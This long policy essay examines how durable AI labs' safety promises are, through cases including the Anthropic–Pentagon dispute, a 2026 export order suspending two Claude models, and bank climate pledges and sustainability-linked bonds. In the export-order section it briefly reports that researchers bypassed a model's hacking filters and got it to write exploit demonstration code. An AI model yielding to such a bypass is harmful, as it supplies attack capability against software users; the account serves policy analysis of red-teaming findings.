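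I think the reply succeeds against the boycott and the government-wide ban, but not against the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude. A military that distrusts a supplier has good reason to replace it, even if the distrust is mistaken, and an analysis in Lawfare points out that "the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." The military may also need to keep the supplier's model out of weapons built by others, though Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already offer ways to do this. Neither reason justifies making an arts agency stop using Claude or a contractor remove it from a chatbot.

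The democratic argument also depends on "lawful" meaning roughly what elected legislators have approved, but much of the law on military AI comes from the executive branch. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a department policy, which a secretary can rewrite without Congress. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Agencies can also buy some data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine that data into profiles of individuals. An "any lawful use" term isn't a durable limit, because it permits more whenever an administration loosens its own rules.

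Anthropic weakened its position by trying to be flexible. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, the company's leaders proposed that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibition. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, but an officer who has to call a company during an operation would reasonably see that as a veto. A fixed exclusion that both sides understand before the contract begins is easier to defend, even though it allows fewer uses.

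### What OpenAI's limits rest on

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept three limits: the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the limits on the Pentagon's use of models are based largely on existing law. The Pentagon may not use a model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or its own policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't always require human control, the limit might not cover every case the public would expect. The surveillance excerpts also refer to existing law, namely the Fourth Amendment and intelligence law.

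OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the limits would remain if a later administration weakened those rules. This would work like the stabilization clauses that energy investors negotiate and would improve on a plain "any lawful use" term, but outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's claim from excerpts. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added a sentence to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further agreement.

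OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It supplies its models only through the cloud, with its own safety filters, and not for installation on devices such as drones. Engineers with security clearances are supposed to help oversee the work. These measures could make a breach easier to detect, whereas Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. They raise q, the chance of enforcement, in the condition C ≤ R + qF + H.

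But the engineers need clearances from the government they are watching, and courts have been reluctant to review clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. The engineers also can't object to a use the contract allows merely because they dislike it.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". But he was criticizing a rival that had just won the business his company had lost, and OpenAI's filters could stop some uses that Anthropic's contract could only forbid. Because OpenAI runs its models in the cloud behind its own filters, it also has more power to interrupt the military than Anthropic had over a static model. If that power alone made a supplier dangerous, OpenAI would be the greater risk. The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's terms suggests that it cared at least as much about a supplier's willingness to cooperate as about its power to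 interrupt.

### Google's pledge

Google tried refusing to sell. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used the company's AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

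The pledge did restrain Google, but it didn't stop the Pentagon. Other companies continued the work on Maven.

On February 4, 2025, fifteen days after Trump returned to office, Google removed from its AI principles the list of things it wouldn't build. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and efforts to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. That December, the Pentagon launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

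Competition had already changed the industry before the election, so the timing of Google's reversal doesn't show that the election caused it. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Anthropic had begun supplying defense agencies the same year. Google had kept its 2018 pledge through Trump's first term, when it had less to gain from military AI and its employees were in a stronger position to object. Google could rewrite the pledge on its own, just as a lab can rewrite its scaling policy.

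### Which limits survive

A contractual limit lasts only as long as the contract, and it is weak even then. If the Pentagon breaks the limit, the lab can generally seek money but not an order to stop, and the award can be small. The US Navy copied 3D software made by Bitmanagement, a German company, onto hundreds of thousands of computers without the necessary licenses. Bitmanagement asked for about $155 million, and in 2022 a court awarded it $154,400.

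It would be even harder to put a dollar value on a forbidden use of AI. If an agency used a model for mass surveillance, the lab might lose no money, and the people under surveillance would have no rights under the contract, so the penalty F would be close to zero.

The lab has better leverage if it can withhold the next model. An AI model can fall behind its rivals within months, so a customer that breaks the limits would risk being left with an outdated one. To keep this leverage, the lab should sell each new model under a separate order that it is free to decline. Standard federal terms require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is unresolved, so a single contract covering all future models could require the lab to keep supplying a customer it believes is in breach.

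Technical limits don't depend on a lawsuit. A model trained to refuse help with biological weapons will usually do so no matter who is in office, though someone with access to its weights may be able to train the refusal out. These limits work best when the forbidden request is easy to recognize. A model that analyzes satellite images can't detect whether a person will review its work before a missile launch, and a model that sorts phone records can't easily detect whether a judge approved their collection. Both of Anthropic's prohibitions depended heavily on this kind of context.

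Technical limits also carry a legal risk after the D.C. Circuit's decision, because the majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence against Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might make them a supply chain risk. A lab can reduce the legal risk by listing the restrictions before the sale, keeping them fixed in the delivered version, and letting the military test them. The military would then know which tasks the model was built to refuse.

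Refusing to sell is the most durable of the three while the lab's leaders remain committed to it, because it needs no monitoring or cooperation from the customer. Its weakness is that the government can make refusing expensive. If the Pentagon had simply ended Anthropic's agreement, the company would have lost at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it.

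The two court cases are therefore largely about C, the cost of keeping a promise. Lin's ruling brings that cost closer to the value of the lost contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the government add to it the loss of work for other defense contractors. A large commercial lab may still be able to afford this. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $200 million in a little over a day. A small company that sells mostly to the military would probably have to give in. The government could also go further and try to compel a sale, or use other powers to restrict a model, as it did with the export directive of June 2026.

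A lab that does sell to the military should publish its few absolute exclusions before the first contract and apply them to every customer. If the government invoked the Defense Production Act, the lab could then argue more easily that the exclusions are regular terms of sale. Anthropic's prohibitions were already in place when Hegseth objected. That didn't save the agreement, but it helped in court, because Lin found it telling that the Pentagon had worked under the prohibitions for two years without calling them a security risk.

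The contract should also specify what happens if either side ends it. Anthropic offered to help with a transition, but the Pentagon had no reason to rely on an offer made during a dispute. A lab could instead promise at the start to keep its current model running for six months after either side leaves, with the same exclusions in force. That would address a commander's fear of a sudden cutoff while keeping the limits.

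## Government orders to withdraw a model

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used an export control to make Anthropic disable two of its models for every customer in the world. Until then, the department had applied export controls to AI mostly by limiting sales of advanced chips. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, officials feared that Anthropic might one day disable a model they relied on.

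### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters to block dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards. It had also approved the launch, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

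Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the filters. They got Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said that officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

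Lutnick's letter required a license before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. This included the company's own employees unless they were US citizens or permanent residents. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that people sign up for such a service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

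On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable stayed restricted, and he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he ended the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned on July 1.

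The government never published the June 12 letter, but reporters saw copies and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. The terms of the order are therefore much better established than the reasons for it.

| Question | Documented | Inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| What did the order require? | A license before any foreign national could have either model | Whether remote use of a model is legally an export |
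| What was the danger? | Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models | How far Amazon's finding supported that fear |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Officials asked it to withdraw the model, and it didn't do so before the letter | Whether officials had told it enough to fix the problem |
| Why did the order end? | Anthropic built a new filter and made commitments to the government | Whether the filter, the commitments or outside pressure mattered most |

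### The law behind the letter

In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department privately notifies one company that it needs a license for a specified export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. The department has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the Commerce Department demand a license if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order because the order also shut out Canadians and Britons.

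It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

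One argument for the government is that a foreign company can train its own model on another model's answers, so access might let it extract the technology bit by bit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a stretch, because the department has said that potential access alone doesn't release a technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if people need them to build hacking tools that the rules cover. He found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, although he wrote before the letter leaked.

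The order was easiest to justify where it covered foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein notes that those employees may include researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would get the order lifted.

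### A justified emergency measure?

David Sacks gave the administration's account in a post reported by Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and that Dario Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem. He also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

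If officials believed that foreign spies could use the bypass to exploit Mythos's hacking abilities, it was reasonable to cut off access before settling the details. They had grounds to worry, because Anthropic itself had held back an earlier Mythos model for fear of what it could do. A determined attacker might also be able to do worse than the Amazon researchers demonstrated.

The case against the order starts with Anthropic's own tests, in which several less capable models found the same software flaws and every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Commerce put no similar control on any of them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, celebrated the order. When a reporter asked Lutnick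 in September whether he trusted Amodei, his answer sounded more like a judgment about obedience than about software: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

The strongest evidence that the government didn't deliberately target Anthropic is how it treated OpenAI. On June 26, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Officials seem to have been worried about the hacking abilities of AI models in general. OpenAI agreed to the government's request and Anthropic didn't, but OpenAI only had to limit a launch, which is easier than recalling a product from hundreds of millions of users.

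A real concern and a poor process probably explain more of the record than a plan to punish Anthropic does. The order's speed is defensible, but its breadth and the lack of any stated test for lifting it are much harder to defend. Fable already sent blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic could probably have blocked nearly all cybersecurity requests for a few days and kept the rest of the service running. Nothing in the public record shows that either side proposed this.

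### The process Anthropic wanted

Anthropic was in an awkward position to object, because days earlier Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground an airplane, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. On the night of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should have this power, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

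Anthropic (2026) had described safeguards against government overreach in its Advanced AI Framework that month. They included requirements that an agency ask a court for any remedy and hold equally capable models to the same standards. The agency could act only on specific failings, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. If the danger was imminent, a temporary order could take effect before a court ruled, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The Commerce Department did not go to court in June, and its order applied "until further notice".

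However, the proposal doesn't cover a case like the one in June. Amazon's finding reached the government after the release, so it wasn't in any evaluator's report, and under the strictest version of the proposal the agency couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk. Labs also have an interest in a process that makes their products harder to recall. A law could address both problems by letting the agency act on new evidence for, say, ten days, after which it would need an independent evaluator's report and a judge's approval.

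### What the order did to other promises

Customers lost a service they had paid for and built products on. Legion told the court it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion sued the government, but a customer with a strict enough contract could also sue the lab.

The effect on outside testing could be more serious for safety. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its release, and the order made it illegal to give foreign testers access without a license. A lab that promises to let a foreign institute examine each new model may therefore suddenly have to break that promise. An order like this could also forbid a lab from giving European officials the access they can demand under the EU's AI Act. The lab could then obey both the order and the Act only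 by withdrawing the model from Europe.

The order also reversed a release that had already gone through Anthropic's own procedures, and it left the company with new duties to the government. Under Lutnick's June 30 letter, Anthropic must look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, notes that the letter provides no criteria for doing so, no hearing and no appeal.

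These commitments are credible and enforceable because Anthropic knows what would happen if it broke them, but they aren't durable. A Commerce secretary who lost interest could release the company from all of them, and outsiders can't hold it to specific terms because neither side has published them.

Frank warnings may also become rarer. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the security researcher Peter Girnus's argument that a company describing its product as a munition "in every press release" shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it. Other labs could conclude that it is safer to say less about what their models can do.

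### Preparing for the next order

Between the 1 p.m. call and the letter at 5:21, Anthropic faced a request it had no legal duty to follow. A lab should decide in advance how it will respond to such a call, and the rule should be the same whoever is president.

A lab could promise that if the government asks it to restrict a model, it will tighten its filters on the ability in question for up to 72 hours while it requests the evidence in writing. An outside evaluator would then judge whether the problem was serious enough to keep the restriction. If the government issued a binding order, the lab would comply, disclose what it could, and go to court if it thought the order unlawful. The lab should not act as quickly on a request to remove a safeguard, because it can't undo harm from misuse, whereas it can restore access later.

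The evaluator would need an agreed scale. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on added ability. For the worst cases, the company promises to begin deploying countermeasures immediately, but its outline includes no score at which it would withdraw a model. Adding one would give officials a published standard for checking a decision to keep a model running.

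The lab's rule should also cover the end of an order. Officials may lift an order because they have struck a deal or expect to lose in court, neither of which makes the model safer. Before restoring access, the lab should repeat its own release tests and publish the results. Anthropic came fairly close to this in June, when it trained the new filter and had CAISI test it.

Better access controls would let a lab obey a narrow order without cutting off all its users. Mythos 5 was easier to restore in stages because its users were known organizations that Lutnick could list. A lab could offer its most sensitive functions only to organizations it has verified, and build the model's access controls so that each function can be turned off separately.

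Sorting all users by nationality is less attractive, and not only because checking hundreds of millions of passports would be intrusive. Because Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well, the order hurt American companies, which had the standing and the motive to complain. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, the government would have faced less pressure at home and might have kept the ban longer.

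Disclosure matters more for is-informed letters than for most orders, because the government doesn't publish them. Anthropic announced the June order the same evening, but described the letter instead of reproducing it. A lab could commit to disclosing any order within a day, wherever the law allows, including which models and people it covers and what legal authority it cites. It should also publish whatever it promises in exchange for having an order lifted. AI models need accurate information about the order as well, since users will ask them what happened. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5, which tell the model to confirm the suspension if a user asks and to check for newer information.

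Customer contracts should specifically cover government-ordered withdrawals. An 18-day loss of service is too long for the small credits that usually compensate for an outage, and perhaps too short to justify ending a contract. Spencer Fane recommends remedies that increase with the length of the suspension. A contract might require the provider to give notice within a day and stop charging for the missing model, help customers move to another model after a week, and let them leave after 30 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to find every internal tool that calls the model, including those that switch to the newest version automatically.

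A contract term covering government withdrawal orders should excuse the lab only from supplying the suspended model, because a broader term would have the same flaw as an ordinary change-in-law clause. The contract should require any substitute model to have the same safeguards, or stronger ones if it is more capable.

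## Finance: pooled pledges and priced promises

The six biggest US banks abandoned their shared climate pledge without a government order, all leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 6, 2024, and January 7, 2025, before Donald Trump returned to office. Earlier in 2024, the Italian power company Enel had missed an emissions target, partly because governments made it burn more coal, and it paid its investors millions of euros in extra interest. Enel had agreed to that penalty when it borrowed the money, whereas the banks could leave their pledge at almost no cost.

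### How the alliance worked

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began on April 21, 2021, with 43 banks. The United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative supplied the staff, and twelve banks and a UN representative steered the alliance. Before members began leaving, it had 145 banks in 44 countries, with 41% of the world's banking assets.

Each bank's chief executive signed a promise to bring the emissions from the bank's lending and investments into line with net zero by 2050. Within 18 months, the bank had to set targets for 2030 or sooner for the highest-emitting sectors it financed, and within 36 months it had to set them for more sectors. It also had to publish its emissions and progress every year.

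The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023) set mild penalties. A bank that fell short would first discuss a plan with the staff. The steering group could then declare it "inactive" for up to six months and, as a last resort, remove it from the list of members. A bank that wanted to leave only had to give a week's notice.

Because leaving was so easy, members could shape the rules by threatening to leave. JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly threatened to go in 2022 over tougher enforcement of targets, and the alliance then made clear that it would add no requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. Triodos, a Dutch bank, warned in 2023 that it might reconsider its membership if new guidelines were too weak, BusinessLIVE (2024) reported. In April 2024, members expanded their duties to cover the bonds and shares they help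 clients sell.

### Five weeks of departures

Republican officials had been attacking the alliance for years. Attorneys general from 19 states opened an investigation into leading US banks in 2022, according to Climate Home News, and some members of Congress alleged that membership broke antitrust law. The alliance had tried to prevent such allegations by forbidding members to coordinate their business decisions and letting each bank set its own targets. No court is known to have found that the alliance broke the law, but the banks still faced the cost of defending themselves. In late November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, alleging that they had used climate groups to help hold down coal production.

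Goldman Sachs left on December 6, nine days after that suit, according to The Star's *Exodus by US banks worries climate advocates* (2025). Wells Fargo announced its exit on December 20 without explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says It’s Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024). Citigroup and Bank of America left at the end of the month, and Morgan Stanley in early January. JPMorgan Chase was the last of the six to leave, on January 7, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025). Canada's biggest banks followed within weeks, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer.

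The remaining members tried to save the alliance by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 they voted "overwhelmingly" to stop requiring members to align their financing with 1.5°C of warming, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*. On August 27 the alliance paused its work while members voted on replacing the alliance with guidelines. It closed on October 3 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

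Investors may have helped the departures spread. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and found that leaving had no significant effect, on average, on the departing bank's share price, but that shares of the banks that stayed fell on several exit dates. A pooled pledge protects its members as long as the large ones stay, because critics have to take on the whole group. Once the large members leave, the rest become easier targets and get less credit for staying.

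The group of six companies that signed the White House accord could break up in the same way. Each company would be safer if it also wrote the accord's duties into its own contracts, which could outlast the group and would carry less antitrust risk.

### Did leaving change what the banks did?

Membership seems to have made little difference to lending. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared European members with other banks, using the European Central Bank's records of individual loans. Members cut their lending to the sectors they had targeted by about 20% after 2018, but banks that had made no pledge cut theirs just as much, according to The Japan Times (2024). The study could rule out an extra cut of more than 2.6% by members. Members' borrowers were also no more likely than other companies to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. But the members'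 ratings for environmental and social conduct rose after they joined.

Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments*, reached a similar result for 59 banking groups worldwide from 2015 to 2022, though they looked mainly at older climate initiatives. They measured lending to whole industries, so they would have missed a bank moving its loans from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one. Some studies of individual companies have found such shifts.

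These studies cover years before the departures. For what came afterwards, Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), an annual count by campaign groups, estimates each bank's financing of fossil fuel companies. Adding up its figures for three groups of banks gives these totals, in billions of dollars:

| Banks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2024 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six US banks that left | 176 | 230 | 252 | +30% | +10% |
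| Five large Canadian banks that left | 110 | 132 | 127 | +20% | −4% |
| Truist, PNC and US Bancorp, which never joined | 41 | 49 | 57 | +19% | +16% |

The six US banks increased their fossil fuel financing far more in 2024, when they were members for almost the whole year, than in 2025, when they weren't. In 2025 their financing also grew more slowly than that of the three US banks that had never joined. Nothing in these figures suggests that leaving caused a surge in financing, but one year of data can't settle the question, especially as the totals include refinanced loans and leave out most loans with only one lender.

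The banks did change their written policies. Twelve of the fifteen North American banks in the count now have no meaningful commitments on fossil fuels, according to BankTrack, a group that monitors banks. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs replaced their bans on financing certain coal and Arctic projects with case-by-case reviews. Outsiders can check whether a bank is keeping to a ban, so losing the bans may matter more in future years than it did in 2025.

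Judging whether the White House accord works will take the same kind of comparison. If the six signatories all hire auditors and tighten their controls, but Microsoft, which didn't sign, does so just as quickly, the accord probably wasn't the reason.

### Enel's missed target

The interest rate on a sustainability-linked bond rises if the borrower misses a stated environmental or social target. The borrower can spend the money raised on anything.

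Enel is the largest corporate issuer of these bonds. On ten of them, it promised that its power plants would emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour in 2023. They emitted 160 grams, about 8% above the target, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*. That was still down from 365 grams in 2017 and 229 in 2022.

The miss raised the interest rate on all ten bonds by 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point. The cost is easy to work out:

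**extra interest per year = amount borrowed × increase in the rate**

The bonds were worth €5.75 billion and $4.75 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. A quarter of a percent of those sums is €14.4 million and $11.9 million, together about €25 million a year. TwentyFour Asset Management put the total over the bonds' remaining life at around €83 million, and GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* put it at up to €96 million.

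After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments compelled power companies to keep coal plants running longer than planned. This gave Enel a good excuse not to pay, but GlobalCapital notes that the company didn't try to avoid paying. The industry's voluntary principles for these bonds allow exceptions when regulation changes drastically. A lab's critics should look for such an exception in any similar promise, because it would excuse the lab in exactly the situation the promise was meant to survive.

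The case is weaker evidence that such payments change behavior. The extra interest compensated investors, but it didn't keep any coal plants closed and was too small to do so. A year of it equaled little more than two hours of Enel's 2023 revenue, which was about €95 billion.

### Easy targets and small penalties

Enel's penalty was typical. Among the largest bonds, which make up half the market, the average penalty is only 25 basis points, according to BloombergNEF. The targets also tend to be easy. Feldhutter et al. (2024) estimated in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* that a company has on average a 14% to 39% chance of missing its target.

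The timing of a bond can reduce the penalty further. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for ten years and has to meet its target by the end of year seven. If it misses, it pays an extra $2.5 million in each of the last three years, or $7.5 million in total. A later deadline would leave fewer years of extra interest. A *call option* would let the company repay the bond early, at the end of year seven, and avoid the higher rate entirely, although it may have to borrow again on worse terms.

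Some companies may even profit from a promise they break. Kölbel and Lambillon (2023) calculated in *Who pays for sustainability?* that these bonds saved the issuer an average of 9 basis points a year compared with its ordinary bonds. On the $1 billion bond that is $9 million over ten years, so the company would come out $1.5 million ahead even if it missed the target and paid the full penalty. Feldhutter et al. found a saving of only 1 to 2 basis points, or $1 million to $2 million on the same bond. That roughly matches the expected penalty of about $1 million to $3 million, based on their odds of a miss.

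If the savings are that small, companies have little reason to offer a serious penalty. Lefournier (2023), in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, argues that no choice of penalty size, timing or probability can lower a company's borrowing cost by much. Studies disagree on whether investors pay more for bonds with larger penalties. Feldhutter et al. found that bond prices depend strongly on the size of the penalty, whereas Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, in *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found that investors reward a company for having a penalty clause but not for making the penalty large.

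The bonds may do some good despite these weaknesses. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found evidence that issuing them affects how much companies cut their emissions. A company that has published a target and a deadline may work to meet them to protect its reputation, whatever the interest rate.

Investors also gain when the company misses its target. On the day Enel confirmed the higher rate, one of the affected bonds did better than a comparable Enel bond with no link to the target. By Williamson's test, this makes bondholders poor holders of collateral. They have no reason to press the company to improve, and may even hope that it misses the target.

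### When the government owes the money

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) concerned a promise made by the government. In the 1980s, many savings banks (thrifts) were failing, and the federal fund that insured their deposits couldn't afford to rescue them all. So regulators encouraged healthy thrifts to take over failing ones by offering favorable accounting treatment instead of cash.

Suppose a failing thrift owed its depositors $100 million but had assets worth only $80 million. A healthy thrift that took it over would be $20 million worse off. Regulators let the buyer record that gap as an asset called *supervisory goodwill* and count it toward the capital it was legally required to hold. In 1989 Congress largely ended this practice. The buyer's capital fell by $20 million on paper, and regulators could now seize a thrift that had been in good standing the year before. Some buyers raised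 new money in time, but many failed.

Three of the buyers sued for breach of contract, and seven of the nine justices sided with them, though in three separate opinions. Congress had been free to change the law, but the government owed damages because, in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* opinion, "the terms assigning the risk of regulatory change to the Government are enforceable". The sovereign acts doctrine didn't protect the government.

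A lab might spend heavily on a safeguard in return for a federal promise. For example, an agency might ask a lab to build a secure data center and promise to buy a set amount of the center's computing for five years. The contract should specify that the government bears the loss if a later law or order prevents the purchase. Without that term, a court could easily conclude that the lab had accepted the risk itself. A policy announcement or executive order wouldn't be enough to shift that risk to the government, and the official who signs the contract needs legal authority to make the promise.

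Even a clear term only gets the lab money. The thrifts never got their accounting treatment back, and payment was slow. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, about 33 of some 122 related cases were still open in 2006, ten years after the ruling and seventeen after the law. Glendale Federal, one of the original three, won about $909 million at trial in 1999, but got only about $381 million after an appeal. Damages would also go to the lab rather than to the people the safeguard protected, and a lab that has been paid for a lost contract may have no reason to keep the safeguard running.

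### A bond for a safety promise

No AI lab is known to have issued a bond tied to a safety promise, but the components needed for one exist. For example, a lab could promise not to release a model that could help novices make biological weapons until an outside evaluator confirms that specified safeguards work. The lab would put money in escrow with a trustee, who would return it at the end of the term if the lab had kept the promise.

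Releasing such a model without the evaluator's signed confirmation should trigger the payment. A catastrophe would be a poor trigger because it would come too late, and a lab could be reckless for years without causing one. The contract also has to quote the promise word for word instead of referring to the lab's current policy. A bond tied to Anthropic's policy would have weakened along with its pause commitment. *Silent Revision* traces the change from that commitment to a later duty to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

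The scoring rules that Wang and colleagues wrote for the White House pledges are a good model for wording a safety bond, because they specify what doesn't count. For example, a company earns the point for controlling access to model weights only if it has controls specific to the weights. Restricting access to its data or code isn't enough. A bond could likewise specify that a usage policy doesn't count if it merely forbids users to make weapons.

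The trustee should appoint the evaluator from a list agreed at the start, and the lab shouldn't be able to dismiss it. If the lab refuses access, the evaluator can't sign off, so the lab can't gain by hiding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests reducing penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. A bond could do the same by charging, for example, a quarter of the sum for an accidental breach that the lab reports and fixes within a week. If the lab stood to lose the whole sum for any breach, it would have more reason to conceal its mistakes.

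**How large the escrow would have to be.** The escrow has to cover the difference between what the lab would save by breaking the promise and what it would lose even without the escrow, which is the role of collateral in the condition C ≤ R + qF + H. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $180 million a day. If keeping the promise delayed a release by 30 days, and the new model would have added a fifth to revenue, the delay would cost about $1.1 billion. If the lab would lose $300 million in reputation by breaking the promise, the escrow would have to cover the other $800 million. With only an 80% chance that the evaluator caught the breach, it would need to hold $1 billion, which is five or six days of revenue, or 1.5% of a year's. The reputation figure and the odds are guesses, but the result is probably the right order of magnitude.

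A bond like Enel's would fall far short of this. On $10 billion of debt with five years left, an extra 25 basis points would cost the lab $125 million. A $1 billion penalty would require an increase of two percentage points. The sum should also grow with the company, because an amount that deters a lab today may be trivial once its revenue has doubled. The lab could top up the escrow each quarter to keep it at 1.5% of the past year's revenue.

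The lab should have no right to withdraw the money early, because such a right would work like a call option. If the lab forfeits the escrow, the trustee could pay the money to a biodefense research fund that has no part in judging the breach. That way neither investors nor the federal government would gain from a breach.

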